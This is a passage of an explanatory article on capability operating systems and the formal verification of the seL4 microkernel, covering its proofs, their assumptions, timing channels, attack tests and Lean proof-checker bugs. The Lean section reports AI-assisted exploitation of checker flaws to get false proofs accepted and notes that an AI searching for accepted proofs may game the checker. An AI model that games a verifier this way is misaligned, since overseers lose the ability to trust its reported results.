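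The proof covered a mathematical model of EROS, not its code, so a bug in the kernel could still have broken confinement. In his 2005 reply to Brunswick, Shapiro said that his group had also made "a fairly serious model checking effort" on the real code, an automated search for behaviour that departs from the model, but he agreed that there could still be bugs. In *Opinions sought* (Shapiro 2025), a discussion with other capability researchers, he said that the most important question about such proofs is whether the model is faithful to the system. He thought that Weber's model matched EROS closely, but called this his "subjective and biased opinion".

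In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved limits on how programs' access can change under seL4, and connected their proof to the kernel's C code.

### CapROS, Coyotos and BitC

By mid-1999, Charlie Landau, one of the programmers who had joined Key Logic, had agreed to coordinate open-source work on EROS. He later developed the EROS code further as CapROS. Shapiro took a position at Johns Hopkins University and turned to a redesign. In the abstract of his talk *Lessons from the EROS Experiment*, Shapiro (2004) called EROS and L4 the two fastest microkernels in the world, but said he would also discuss challenges that the EROS design had not overcome. He intended the next system to succeed both EROS and L4.

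Messaging was one of the difficulties. A 2003 paper from the EROS project examined security goals that seemed to conflict in any fast messaging system, and showed how the conflicts had affected both EROS and L4.

The developers of the new system, Coyotos, wanted a proof of the kernel itself. Shapiro, Northup and colleagues set out this goal in *Toward a Verified, Secure, General-Purpose Microkernel* (2004). They began designing BitC, a programming language meant to be low-level enough for writing a kernel and precise enough for proving things about it. They therefore had to develop a new kernel, a new language and a new proof at the same time.

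Much of the redesign undid choices that dated from Tymshare. In KeyKOS and EROS, a process and its memory map are both arrangements of nodes. In his 2025 account, Shapiro traces this to the disks of the 1970s. The system divided each disk between pages and nodes at installation, and adding a third kind of object risked getting the proportions wrong and wasting space. Wasted space mattered when a 100-megabyte disk was very large. By the 2000s it no longer did, but a significant amount of kernel code existed only to keep these arrangements consistent. Coyotos made processes and memory maps into objects in their own right. It also moved nearly all device drivers out of the kernel and supported machines with several processors, which forced the developers to rework most of the kernel's internals.

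Shapiro and Jonathan Adams got Coyotos running on two families of processor. In 2006 the Hurd's developers, whose mailing list had hosted the discussion of constructors, considered using Coyotos as the basis for a new version of their system, but did not adopt it. Shapiro left to join Microsoft in 2009 without having produced the verified kernel. In 2025 he thought of writing a book about Coyotos, but he would first have had to adapt it to modern processors so that readers could run it.

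By then seL4's code had been formally verified, and Mark Miller asked in the same discussion whether admirers of KeyKOS should put their effort into seL4 instead. Shapiro had attended the meeting where the L4 developers adopted capabilities and had urged them, without success, to include equivalents of space banks and constructors. He believed that L4 systems therefore still lacked a straightforward way to certify that a new program was confined, though he said he was not up to date on them. Adding one would mean redoing much of the verification. He thought L4 had succeeded at isolating a few large components from one another, but that nobody had yet shown how to build a full range of everyday applications on a capability system.

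## What has been proved about seL4, and how?

seL4 belongs to the L4 family of fast microkernels that Shapiro measured EROS against, but like EROS it controls access with capabilities. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe both the kernel and the main proofs about it.

The kernel provides few services. Programs run as threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. An address space determines which memory a thread can use. Threads exchange messages through objects called endpoints, and the kernel notifies device drivers when their devices need attention. seL4 has no files or networking, and its only built-in driver is for the timer that marks the end of each thread's turn.

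In 2014 seL4 had six system calls. One gave up the processor, and the other five required a capability. A program invokes a capability for an endpoint to exchange messages with another program. If the capability is for a kernel object such as a thread, the kernel carries out the request itself, for instance by changing the thread's registers.

Much of this resembles KeyKOS. seL4 has the same single-use capabilities for replies, its error handlers work like KeyKOS's keepers, and a number called a badge shows the receiver which capability a sender used.

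### A kernel with no memory pool

Most kernels allocate memory from a pool, called a heap, whenever they need to store something, such as the details of a new thread. seL4 has no heap. When it starts, it reserves space for its fixed data and a small stack, then gives the first user program capabilities for all the remaining memory. This memory is "untyped", meaning it has no assigned use yet.

Suppose the first program has to start a web server. It invokes an untyped capability to "retype" part of the memory into the objects that the server needs. These include a thread control block, where the kernel keeps the thread's state; page tables, which define the server's address space; a CNode, which stores the server's capabilities; and frames, which are the only objects that hold a program's own data. The kernel returns a capability for each new object.

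The first program can then derive capabilities with the same rights or fewer. It might give the server a read-only capability for a frame containing settings. If it later revokes the original capability for that frame, every capability derived from it stops working and the memory becomes untyped again.

The first program could also give the server some untyped memory and let it create its own objects, as a KeyKOS department could divide up its space bank. KeyKOS relied on the space bank to keep customers' pages apart, but seL4 does this in the kernel, and user programs decide only how much memory each program gets. A program that makes those decisions for a whole system is still part of that system's trusted computing base, but it can be as simple as one that splits the memory into fixed shares at startup.

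The kernel must never let the same memory serve two purposes. If a program had a frame that overlapped its own CNode, it could forge capabilities by writing them there as data. So whenever a program retypes memory, the kernel checks that the new object fits inside the untyped region and doesn't overlap any other object.

This design makes the kernel easier to prove correct. Most system calls allocate no memory, so they can't fail for lack of it. This helped the designers divide most calls into a checking phase, which changes nothing, and an execution phase, which never fails. The proof then doesn't have to cover calls that fail halfway and force the kernel to undo its changes. It also doesn't have to show that memory is shared out sensibly, since the kernel doesn't decide how to share it.

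The security proofs benefit most. The kernel keeps its records about a program in memory that someone supplied for that purpose, so each part of the kernel's dynamic data belongs to a particular program or group of programs. A theorem can then specify who may change which part. Klein and colleagues found this essential for stating and proving the security properties.

Other design choices reduced the work of verification. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and keeps interrupts disabled most of the time. During long operations, such as revoking many capabilities, it checks for waiting interrupts only at chosen points where its data is consistent. Apart from the objects that programs create, its top-level state consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers.

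### Three descriptions of the kernel

The main proof connects three descriptions of seL4, all written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification defines what the kernel does, the executable specification adds how the kernel does it, and the third is a mathematical model of the C code.

The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows the difference. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it must search a series of queues from the highest priority to the lowest, and threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

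The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. Developers connected the prototype to a simulated computer and ran real programs on it before the C kernel existed. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL, and programmers rewrote the kernel by hand in C. They couldn't use the Haskell version as the final kernel because Haskell programs depend on a runtime system that is much larger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify. The runtime system also reclaims memory in a way that doesn't suit real-time work.

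Users don't have to trust the prototype or its translation, because the final theorem relates the C code directly to the abstract specification. The executable specification is only an intermediate step in the proof. An error in the translation would either have made the proof fail or had no effect on the result.

### Forward simulation

The relation between these descriptions is called refinement. The code refines the specification if the specification allows everything users can observe the code doing. The specification can also allow behavior the code never shows. For example, it lets the scheduler choose any ready thread, while the code always chooses a particular one.

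It would be impractical to compare whole runs of the kernel, since a run can go on indefinitely. Forward simulation is a method that needs only single steps. Let σ be a state of the specification and s a state of the code, and choose a relation R such that R(σ, s) means "s correctly represents σ". The proof must show that:

If R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

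If the specification and the code also start in related states, the specification can match each of the code's steps in turn.

In a simplified example, the specification represents the threads that are ready to run as a set Q, and removing a thread t gives Q′ = Q \ {t}. The code stores these threads in a linked list. Each thread's record has "next" and "previous" fields that point to its neighbours, and a variable called "head" points to the first thread. Here R(Q, s) means that Q contains exactly the threads found by starting at head and following the next fields.

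Suppose that Q = {A, B, C} and the list runs A, B, C. To remove B, the code makes two changes:

- (B.previous).next becomes B.next, so A.next is now C.
- (B.next).previous becomes B.previous, so C.previous is now A.

Following the list from head now gives A and C. The specification has Q′ = {A, C}, so R holds again.

However, R isn't enough to prove that this always works. R depends only on the next fields, so it would still hold if B.previous wrongly pointed to C. The first change would then set C.next to C, and following the list would lead from A to B to C and then back to C forever. The list would still contain {A, B, C}, but the specification would have {A, C}.

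The proof therefore needs an invariant, a property that is true in every state the kernel can reach. Here it is that the first thread has no previous thread, and that if x.next = y then y.previous = x. B.previous must then be A, and the removal works. The proof must also show that the removal preserves the invariant. It does, because A.next is now C and C.previous is A. (The first and last threads on a list need separate cases.)

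Adding a thread requires another invariant. Adding B to a set that already contains it changes nothing. But if the code put B at the front of a list that already ran A, B, C, the list would go from B to A and back to B, and C would drop out. Each thread record in seL4 has a flag that shows whether the thread is already in a queue. The code can check this flag before adding the thread, but the proof then has to show that the flag is always right.

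Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort of connecting the abstract and executable specifications. Invariants take so much work because the whole kernel has to preserve them. For example, a stray write in code unrelated to scheduling could still damage the scheduler's list.

Some of the hardest concern the reuse of memory. Before the kernel retypes a region again, nothing may still refer to an object that was there. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so the kernel records which capability came from which in a "derivation tree". This is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in the code. To tell whether a region can be reused, the kernel then needs only a quick pointer check that the region's untyped capability has no descendants.

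Several invariants together make this check sufficient. Every object in use has at least one capability to it, and every capability to an object in the region descends from the region's untyped capability. So if the untyped capability has no descendants, no object in the region is in use. No object elsewhere still refers to the region either, because whenever one object refers to another, the second contains a way to find the first.

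### The functional correctness theorem

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Together, these proofs establish the functional correctness theorem, that the C code refines the abstract specification. The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, reports in *seL4 News* that the team finished on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for an unproved step.

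The proof covers buggy and hostile user programs, because the original model allowed a program to change any memory it had access to in any way. The proof implies that no program can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop or take it over with a buffer overflow, provided that the proof's assumptions about the hardware and some unverified code hold.

Verification also uncovered 144 defects in seL4's C code, Heiser and his co-authors reported in 2009. Student projects and a port to Intel processors had already found 16 before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero.

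The team later extended the proof to the "fast path", 287 lines of hand-tuned C that handle the most common kinds of message. This code makes its checks and changes in a different order from the ordinary code, but the team proved that the result is always the same.

### Integrity

Functional correctness doesn't rule out a flawed specification, so Klein and colleagues also proved security theorems about the abstract specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the C code.

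These theorems depend on a policy, which divides a system into labelled parts and lists what each part may do to the others. Suppose a game on a phone sends payment requests to a banking app through a shared page of memory. The policy gives the game, the app and the page a label each. It lets the game write to the page and the app read it, and grants no other rights between the parts.

A kernel state fits a policy if no part of the system has more authority than the policy gives it. Authority confinement is the theorem that if the kernel's state fits the policy before a step, it also fits afterwards. So if the initial state fits a policy that gives the game no access to the banking app's memory, the game can't gain access, whatever system calls it makes.

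The theorem applies only if the running program does not have complete control over any other part of the system and no part can pass capabilities to another. The second condition excludes the case that had worried Wallach and other critics of capabilities, where untrusted programs pass capabilities to each other. Designers can put two such programs under one label, but then the theorem shows only that the rest of the system is protected from them, not that they are protected from each other.

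Under the integrity theorem, if the kernel moves from one state to another while the game is running, every difference between the two states must be a change that the policy allows the game to make. The game can alter its own memory and the shared page, but not the banking app's memory. If the policy also let the game send messages to the app, the game could wake the app when it was waiting for a message, because waking a waiting receiver is part of sending a message.

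The integrity theorem limits each step, and the authority confinement theorem ensures that the same policy still applies at the next step, so the protection lasts as long as the system runs.

### Confidentiality

It is harder to state that a program can't learn something than that it can't change something. Comparing memory before and after a step shows what changed, but not what anyone could work out from the change. The confidentiality theorem therefore compares two imaginary runs of the same system that differ only in the secret data. If the program can't tell the runs apart, it has learned nothing about the secret.

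Let s and t be two states that look the same to the game but contain different account balances in the banking app. Suppose the banking app runs for one step, taking s to s′ and t to t′. The theorem requires that s′ and t′ also look the same to the game. If the running program is allowed to send information to the game, this requirement applies only if s and t also look the same to that program, since otherwise it would be allowed to tell the game about the difference. Klein and colleagues extended the theorem from single steps to whole runs.

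The shared page doesn't break the rule, because it only carries information from the game to the app. If the app could write to a page that the game reads, the policy would have to allow information to flow from the app to the game. The theorem would then no longer protect the balances from the game, because it doesn't distinguish what the app should send from what it should keep private.

The original specification was unsuitable for this proof because it left the kernel too many choices. Suppose a specification lets the kernel choose either 0 or 1 for a number that the game can read. Code that chooses 0 when the banking app's balance is low and 1 when it is high refines that specification, which allows both values, but the code leaks information about the balance. The team therefore wrote a second version of the abstract specification that left no such choices visible to programs, and proved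 confidentiality for that version. They kept the original for other proofs.

They also had to change the kernel. Under the old scheduler, one program's activity could affect when another ran, which would reveal something about the first program. The new scheduler divides programs into groups, called domains, and gives each domain fixed turns on the processor. Priorities matter only within a domain. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, confidentiality holds between domains, not between arbitrary threads.

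Fixed turns were inconvenient because developers originally had to set one timetable when they compiled the kernel and keep it for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced in June that it had added and verified a way to load timetables at run time. A system can now give its domains long turns during startup and shorter ones afterwards so that each responds quickly.

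The 2014 theorem also required all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so drivers had to keep checking their devices. It didn't cover covert channels that work through timing.

### Availability

Availability means that one program can't deny another the memory or processor time it is entitled to. Klein and colleagues argued that this follows from integrity and confidentiality, since fully isolated programs can't use up each other's resources, but they didn't prove it as a separate theorem. The argument is easy to see for memory, because a program that asks the kernel to create a thousand threads must supply the memory for them and so can exhaust only its own share.

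Guarantees about timing also require a limit on how long the kernel can take. Researchers used a separate program to analyse the kernel's machine code and calculate the longest time each system call could need on an older Arm processor. The analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that his group had recently repeated it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

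### Starting in the right state

All these security theorems assume that the system starts in a state that fits the policy. Such a state can include a very large number of capabilities. Instead of setting it up by hand, developers can describe every object and capability in a language called capDL, and a startup program creates them.

Klein and colleagues proved that if the startup program finishes, the objects and capabilities match the description. If the program can't finish, it halts the system. In 2014 this proof covered a model of the startup program but not its C code.

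### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated the C code into machine code correctly. GCC is far larger than seL4 and has bugs. The C standard is also ambiguous in places, so GCC could give a line of code a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

The team first tried CompCert, a compiler that comes with its own proof of correctness. The verified kernel crashed when they first compiled it with CompCert, because the instructions for assembling the final program relied on behavior specific to GCC. They soon fixed this. The more serious problem was that CompCert's proof applies only to programs that strictly follow the C standard, and kernels deliberately break some of the standard's rules. For instance, seL4 converts ordinary numbers into memory addresses.

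They therefore kept GCC and checked its output, a method called translation validation. It uses a mathematical model of the Arm processor that researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. The check has three main steps:

1. A tool uses the Arm model to work out what each function in the machine code does, and expresses the result in logic.
2. Other tools convert this result, and the proof's model of the same C function, into a common format.
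3. Two automatic provers, Z3 and SONOLAR, try to show that the machine code does only what the C function allows. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be matched and uses induction on the number of passes.

If every function passes, the machine code refines the C code and therefore the abstract specification. The integrity and confidentiality theorems then apply to the machine code as well. This result is somewhat less certain than the other results about seL4, because it combines several tools and isn't a single theorem in one proof assistant.

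By 2014 the check had succeeded for every function in the original proof with GCC's first level of optimisation, except some hardware-control functions whose correctness the proof already assumed. At the second level, which developers normally used, 214 of 266 functions passed. Most of the others contained hardware instructions that the tools couldn't handle, and 13 failed because of shortcomings in the tools. Users who wanted the full guarantee therefore had to use the first level, which made system calls typically 15% to 25% slower, and 38% slower on the fast path.

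### What is proved on which processor?

Each proof applies to a particular version of the kernel on a particular type of processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, but the May 2026 copy predates two results. Proofcraft announced functional correctness for the "mixed-criticality" version on RISC-V on 29 June and confidentiality for 64-bit Arm on 21 August. With those added, the status in late 2026 is as follows.

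| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
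| Mixed-criticality, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Not yet | Not yet | Not listed |
| Mixed-criticality, 32-bit Arm | Executable specification only | Not yet | Not yet | Not listed |

In a general statement, the seL4 Foundation includes the 64-bit RISC-V version among those with proofs down to the machine code, but its list of configurations gives this property only for 32-bit Arm.

The 64-bit Arm result matters most for new devices because Arm's 64-bit processors are widely used. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists many boards for the verified 64-bit Arm version, including the Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, but only one of the RISC-V boards it lists has a verified version. Ordinary PCs and most servers use x86 processors. The x86 code has been proved to meet its specification, but there is no listed proof of the security theorems for it.

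The mixed-criticality version of seL4 gives the kernel precise control over processor time. It is designed for machines such as cars, where safety-critical and less important programs share a processor. In Heiser's example, a control program needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. If it had top priority, it could run for 20 milliseconds without a break, and network packets might be lost. The mixed-criticality kernel can let a network driver interrupt the control program but limit the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver then uses at most a fifth of the processor time, which leaves the control program plenty of time to meet its deadline.

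This feature required changes throughout the kernel, so the proof was a large task. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of 2027 as the expected completion date for the C proof. Proofcraft finished the RISC-V part more than a year before that, but the date may have included time for the 64-bit Arm version, which is still to come. The June result covers functional correctness only, so a car maker that needs both precise timing and proven confidentiality can't yet get them in one version of seL4.

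None of the verified versions uses more than one processor core, although almost all modern processors have several. A multicore version exists but is unverified. Proofs are much harder when two cores can run kernel code at the same time, because each may change data that the other is using, and the proof has to cover every possible order of events.

Proofcraft is working on a static multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel, so a large part of the existing proof should still apply. Proofcraft's chief scientist, Gerwin Klein, reported progress in April 2026, but the company had not announced a finished proof by late August.

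## How far can the proofs be trusted, and have these systems withstood attack?

Every proof about seL4 is a proof about a mathematical model of it. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues point out in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) that users of any verified system still rely on three assumptions: the model matches the real system, the proved property is the one people want, and the tool that checked the proof is sound. All three apply to seL4, which some of the paper's authors worked on.

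### What the seL4 theorems assume

The theorems assume that the hardware works as documented. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. In many memory chips, a program that accesses the same rows repeatedly and rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program or to the kernel. If a flipped bit is in a page table, the attacker may gain access to memory for which they never held a capability, even though seL4's code has no bug. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" once hardware fails in this way.

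Some devices can also write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory protection. seL4's FAQ says the Arm proof assumes this feature, called direct memory access, is off. If it is on, a faulty network driver could cause its network card to overwrite the kernel with the next packet. Designers can prevent this with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. Otherwise they have to trust every such device and its driver.

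The proof also leaves out a small part of the kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, the boot code, and the code that manages caches and the TLB, the processor's store of recent address translations. Developers have reviewed this code by hand. If an assembly routine failed to replace one register when switching programs, the next program could read what the last one had left there. If the kernel took a page away from a program but left the old translation in the TLB, the program could keep using the page. Other research groups have verified code of this kind, so more work could close these gaps.

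The proof assumes that the kernel has been loaded correctly and is in a consistent initial state, according to Trustworthy Systems, Heiser's research group. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) describes a real flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver that would defeat this assumption. The driver needed access to an internal connection called a bus. An attacker who took over the driver could use the bus to overwrite the phone's bootloader or firmware, because neither was digitally signed. The attacker would then control the phone before any kernel started, even a verified one.

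Finally, the specification has to describe what users need. seL4's original scheduler met its specification, yet one program could learn about another from when it got to run. A specification can also be too weak to build on. Sison told a workshop in July 2026 that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users", meaning the programs that run on it (*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). One example is Microkit, a library used by LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. A proof about Microkit has to assume that the system call for receiving a message leaves the program in a certain state, and the kernel's existing theorems don't provide that statement.

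### Timing channels and time protection

The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover how long operations take, because the processor model behind the proofs leaves out timing. Suppose the game and the banking app from the earlier example take turns on a processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The game can spy on the app in three steps:

1. The game reads a block of its own memory, which fills the cache with the game's data.
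2. The app runs, and the data it uses pushes some of the game's data out of the cache.
3. The game reads its block again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the app used.

If the app uses the customer's balance to look up an interest rate in a table, the game may be able to work out roughly how large the balance is.

In 2019, Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues published a defence called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own section of the large cache outside the processor core, and clears the smaller caches inside the core whenever it switches programs. Clearing can take longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and that delay could leak information, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed.

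Shared memory makes this harder. The policy in the earlier example lets the game write to a page that the app reads, but allows no information to flow back. When the app reads the page, it can change which parts of the page are in the cache. The game can then detect the read by timing its own access to the page. Sison reports that a 2025 student thesis tested three software remedies on seL4. Copying the data between separate pages was slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wasted space. The third remedy, pushing the shared data out of the cache by loading other data, still leaked. The group is now working with a RISC-V design whose hardware can clear one section of the cache at a time.

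Researchers have implemented time protection, a defence against timing channels, in seL4. They measured it on Arm and x86 processors, then moved it to RISC-V, and published a formal definition of it in 2023. In July 2026 they were still proving that seL4's abstract specification provides it, which requires showing that the kernel never uses references to memory outside a fixed set of addresses. They then have to extend the proof to the C code and deal separately with programs that communicate.

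### Have verified systems had bugs?

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost or, in some cases, when machines crash. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

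Eleven of these bugs were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a request. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang. One of the crashes happened in code generated from a verified function. When one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory, and the proof had not covered memory use.

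Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the duplicate check, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and their definition of correctness didn't include this property.

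Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another. They found none, whereas mature unverified systems have had many such bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover and that testers should concentrate on the parts around that code. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its shim layer.

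More recent cases fit this pattern. A program written and proved correct in Lean still depends on Lean's runtime, the unverified code that runs alongside it. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes a flaw in that runtime, found while testing a verified program. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed an enormous size for its contents could make the runtime allocate a 23-byte buffer and then write past its end. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error, dating from 2024, in the formal specification of a verified encryption library. The proof tool was set to accept the relevant module without checking it. This is Symbolic Software's side of a dispute with the library's developers.

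### When the proof checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean accepted a proof of a false statement. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, which he then published. Both Lean's core checker and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

The core checker had skipped some of its checks on certain complicated definitions of data types. Anyone who knew this could prove a contradiction, and in Lean's logic every statement follows from a contradiction. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar had exploited a separate bug in nanoda at the same time. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers said they released a fix within an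 hour of his report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. They say an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Another update in August fixed a bug that let through a false proof, which the developers say nanoda also accepted. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, whose real proof is very long. The trick used a fault in how Lean handles text and did not break the core checker's logic.

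Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said of the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening", because AI models are good at exploiting such flaws. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a proof with several checkers. One of them, con-leche, is the first checker for Lean written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. It is also faster than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library, executing 31% fewer instructions.

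The proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that compile and run con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so users can run both versions and compare the results. The assurance is still partly circular, because the official checker, the one with the bugs, checked con-leche's proof. Claude could in principle have exploited one of those bugs, so Breitner's supervision and rechecks with other tools are important safeguards.

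The proofs about seL4 use Isabelle, which has also had soundness bugs, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post by one of Isabelle's creators. These bugs are unlikely to undermine the seL4 results, because the people who wrote the proofs were looking for errors and would have had to hit a flaw in Isabelle by accident, in a place where it hid a mistake. The risk is greater when an AI system tries many approaches until the checker accepts one, since it may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid proof. Reviewers, including Claude, could tell that Kumar's proof was a cheat, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

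### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

The main evidence of how well seL4 withstands attack comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. HACMS researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked both aircraft at the start of the programme and again after each of its three 18-month phases. The hackers worked for the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

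The red team aimed to take control of the aircraft or disrupt their operation. *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) says that its members had all the documentation and source code and attended design meetings. They easily took over both aircraft in the first round. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the quadcopter's weaknesses included an unencrypted radio link, and that the helicopter was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

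The researchers then put seL4 on each aircraft's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and sends commands to the flight computer. They ran the camera software on Linux in its own partition, separate from the security-critical code. They also rewrote much of that code in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and added checks that commands came from an authorised operator.

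DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then let the team run its own code in the camera partition with full administrator rights, but the team couldn't get out of the partition. It failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and identified no failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

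The programme's guarantees did not cover every attack. The designers accepted that an enemy could jam the radio or steal an authorised operator's identity. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, and relied on the mission computer to shield it from outside attack.

seL4 wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Encrypting the quadcopter's radio link, for instance, would have helped on any operating system. The camera test is the best evidence about seL4 itself, because the attackers already controlled Linux and the kernel's isolation was the main barrier between them and the flight controls.

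In August 2021, anyone at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could try to attack the quadcopter. Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29* describes a working but non-flying drone, with Wi-Fi access to an isolated virtual machine on its mission computer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that participants could do what they liked to the camera software in that virtual machine, but that none took over the drone. Gernot Heiser's *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021) announced that seL4 had beaten them "comprehensively".

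That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a contest at a two-day event. Suppose 30 equally skilled hackers each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success. All 30 would still fail about 4% of the time, so 30 failures would rule out only success rates above about 10%. We would learn even less about a government team with months to prepare. Someone who found a flaw in a kernel used by the military might also prefer to keep it secret.

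The HACMS tests are stronger evidence because the attackers were paid experts who had the source code and had broken into the original systems. A proof can't show that its assumptions hold on a particular aircraft, so attacks are also useful for finding violations, such as a badly configured partition or a device with too much access. However, six weeks of failed attempts don't rule out flaws that the attackers missed.

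### Which Linux flaws would seL4 have prevented?

Biggs and colleagues produced the earlier estimate of how many critical Linux flaws a microkernel would have prevented. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017 and judged how each would have affected a hypothetical bug-free application on an imagined microkernel-based system with Linux's features. The application needed a network connection, storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three flaws for lack of information, leaving 112.

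| Effect of the different design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any microkernel would eliminate the flaw | 33 | 29% |
| Only a verified microkernel would be certain to eliminate it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker could only block a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker could still steal or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No benefit | 5 | 4% |

The first group includes a faulty driver for wireless USB devices. Linux runs the driver in its kernel, so an attacker could crash the machine or possibly take it over. On a microkernel, the driver would be an ordinary program with access to little else. The second group includes an error in how Linux managed memory permissions on some Nexus devices. Any kernel has to manage these permissions itself, so a microkernel could have the same bug unless someone had proved its code correct. The touchscreen flaw is one of the five that neither design would have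 helped with.

The authors conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, but that figure includes the 38% that would still have let an attacker steal or change an application's data. They also assumed that applications would protect themselves, for instance by encrypting files so that a compromised file system couldn't read them. Most existing applications aren't designed that way.

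seL4's creators also did the judging, with Heiser settling disagreements. Someone less committed to microkernels might have moved many flaws into less favourable categories. The sample is also uneven, since 74 of the 115 flaws have identification numbers from 2016 or 2017, and the authors put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

On these figures, separating the parts of the system eliminates almost three times as many flaws as the proof does. But the study counts only Linux's bugs, not any that a new microkernel might introduce. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. The comparison may therefore understate the value of verification.

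## Where are capability systems and verified kernels used today?

Capability systems have spread as complete operating systems, as components placed inside or beneath established ones, and as ideas that established systems have borrowed. The complete systems mostly run specialised equipment, and none has become a common choice for PCs, servers or phones.

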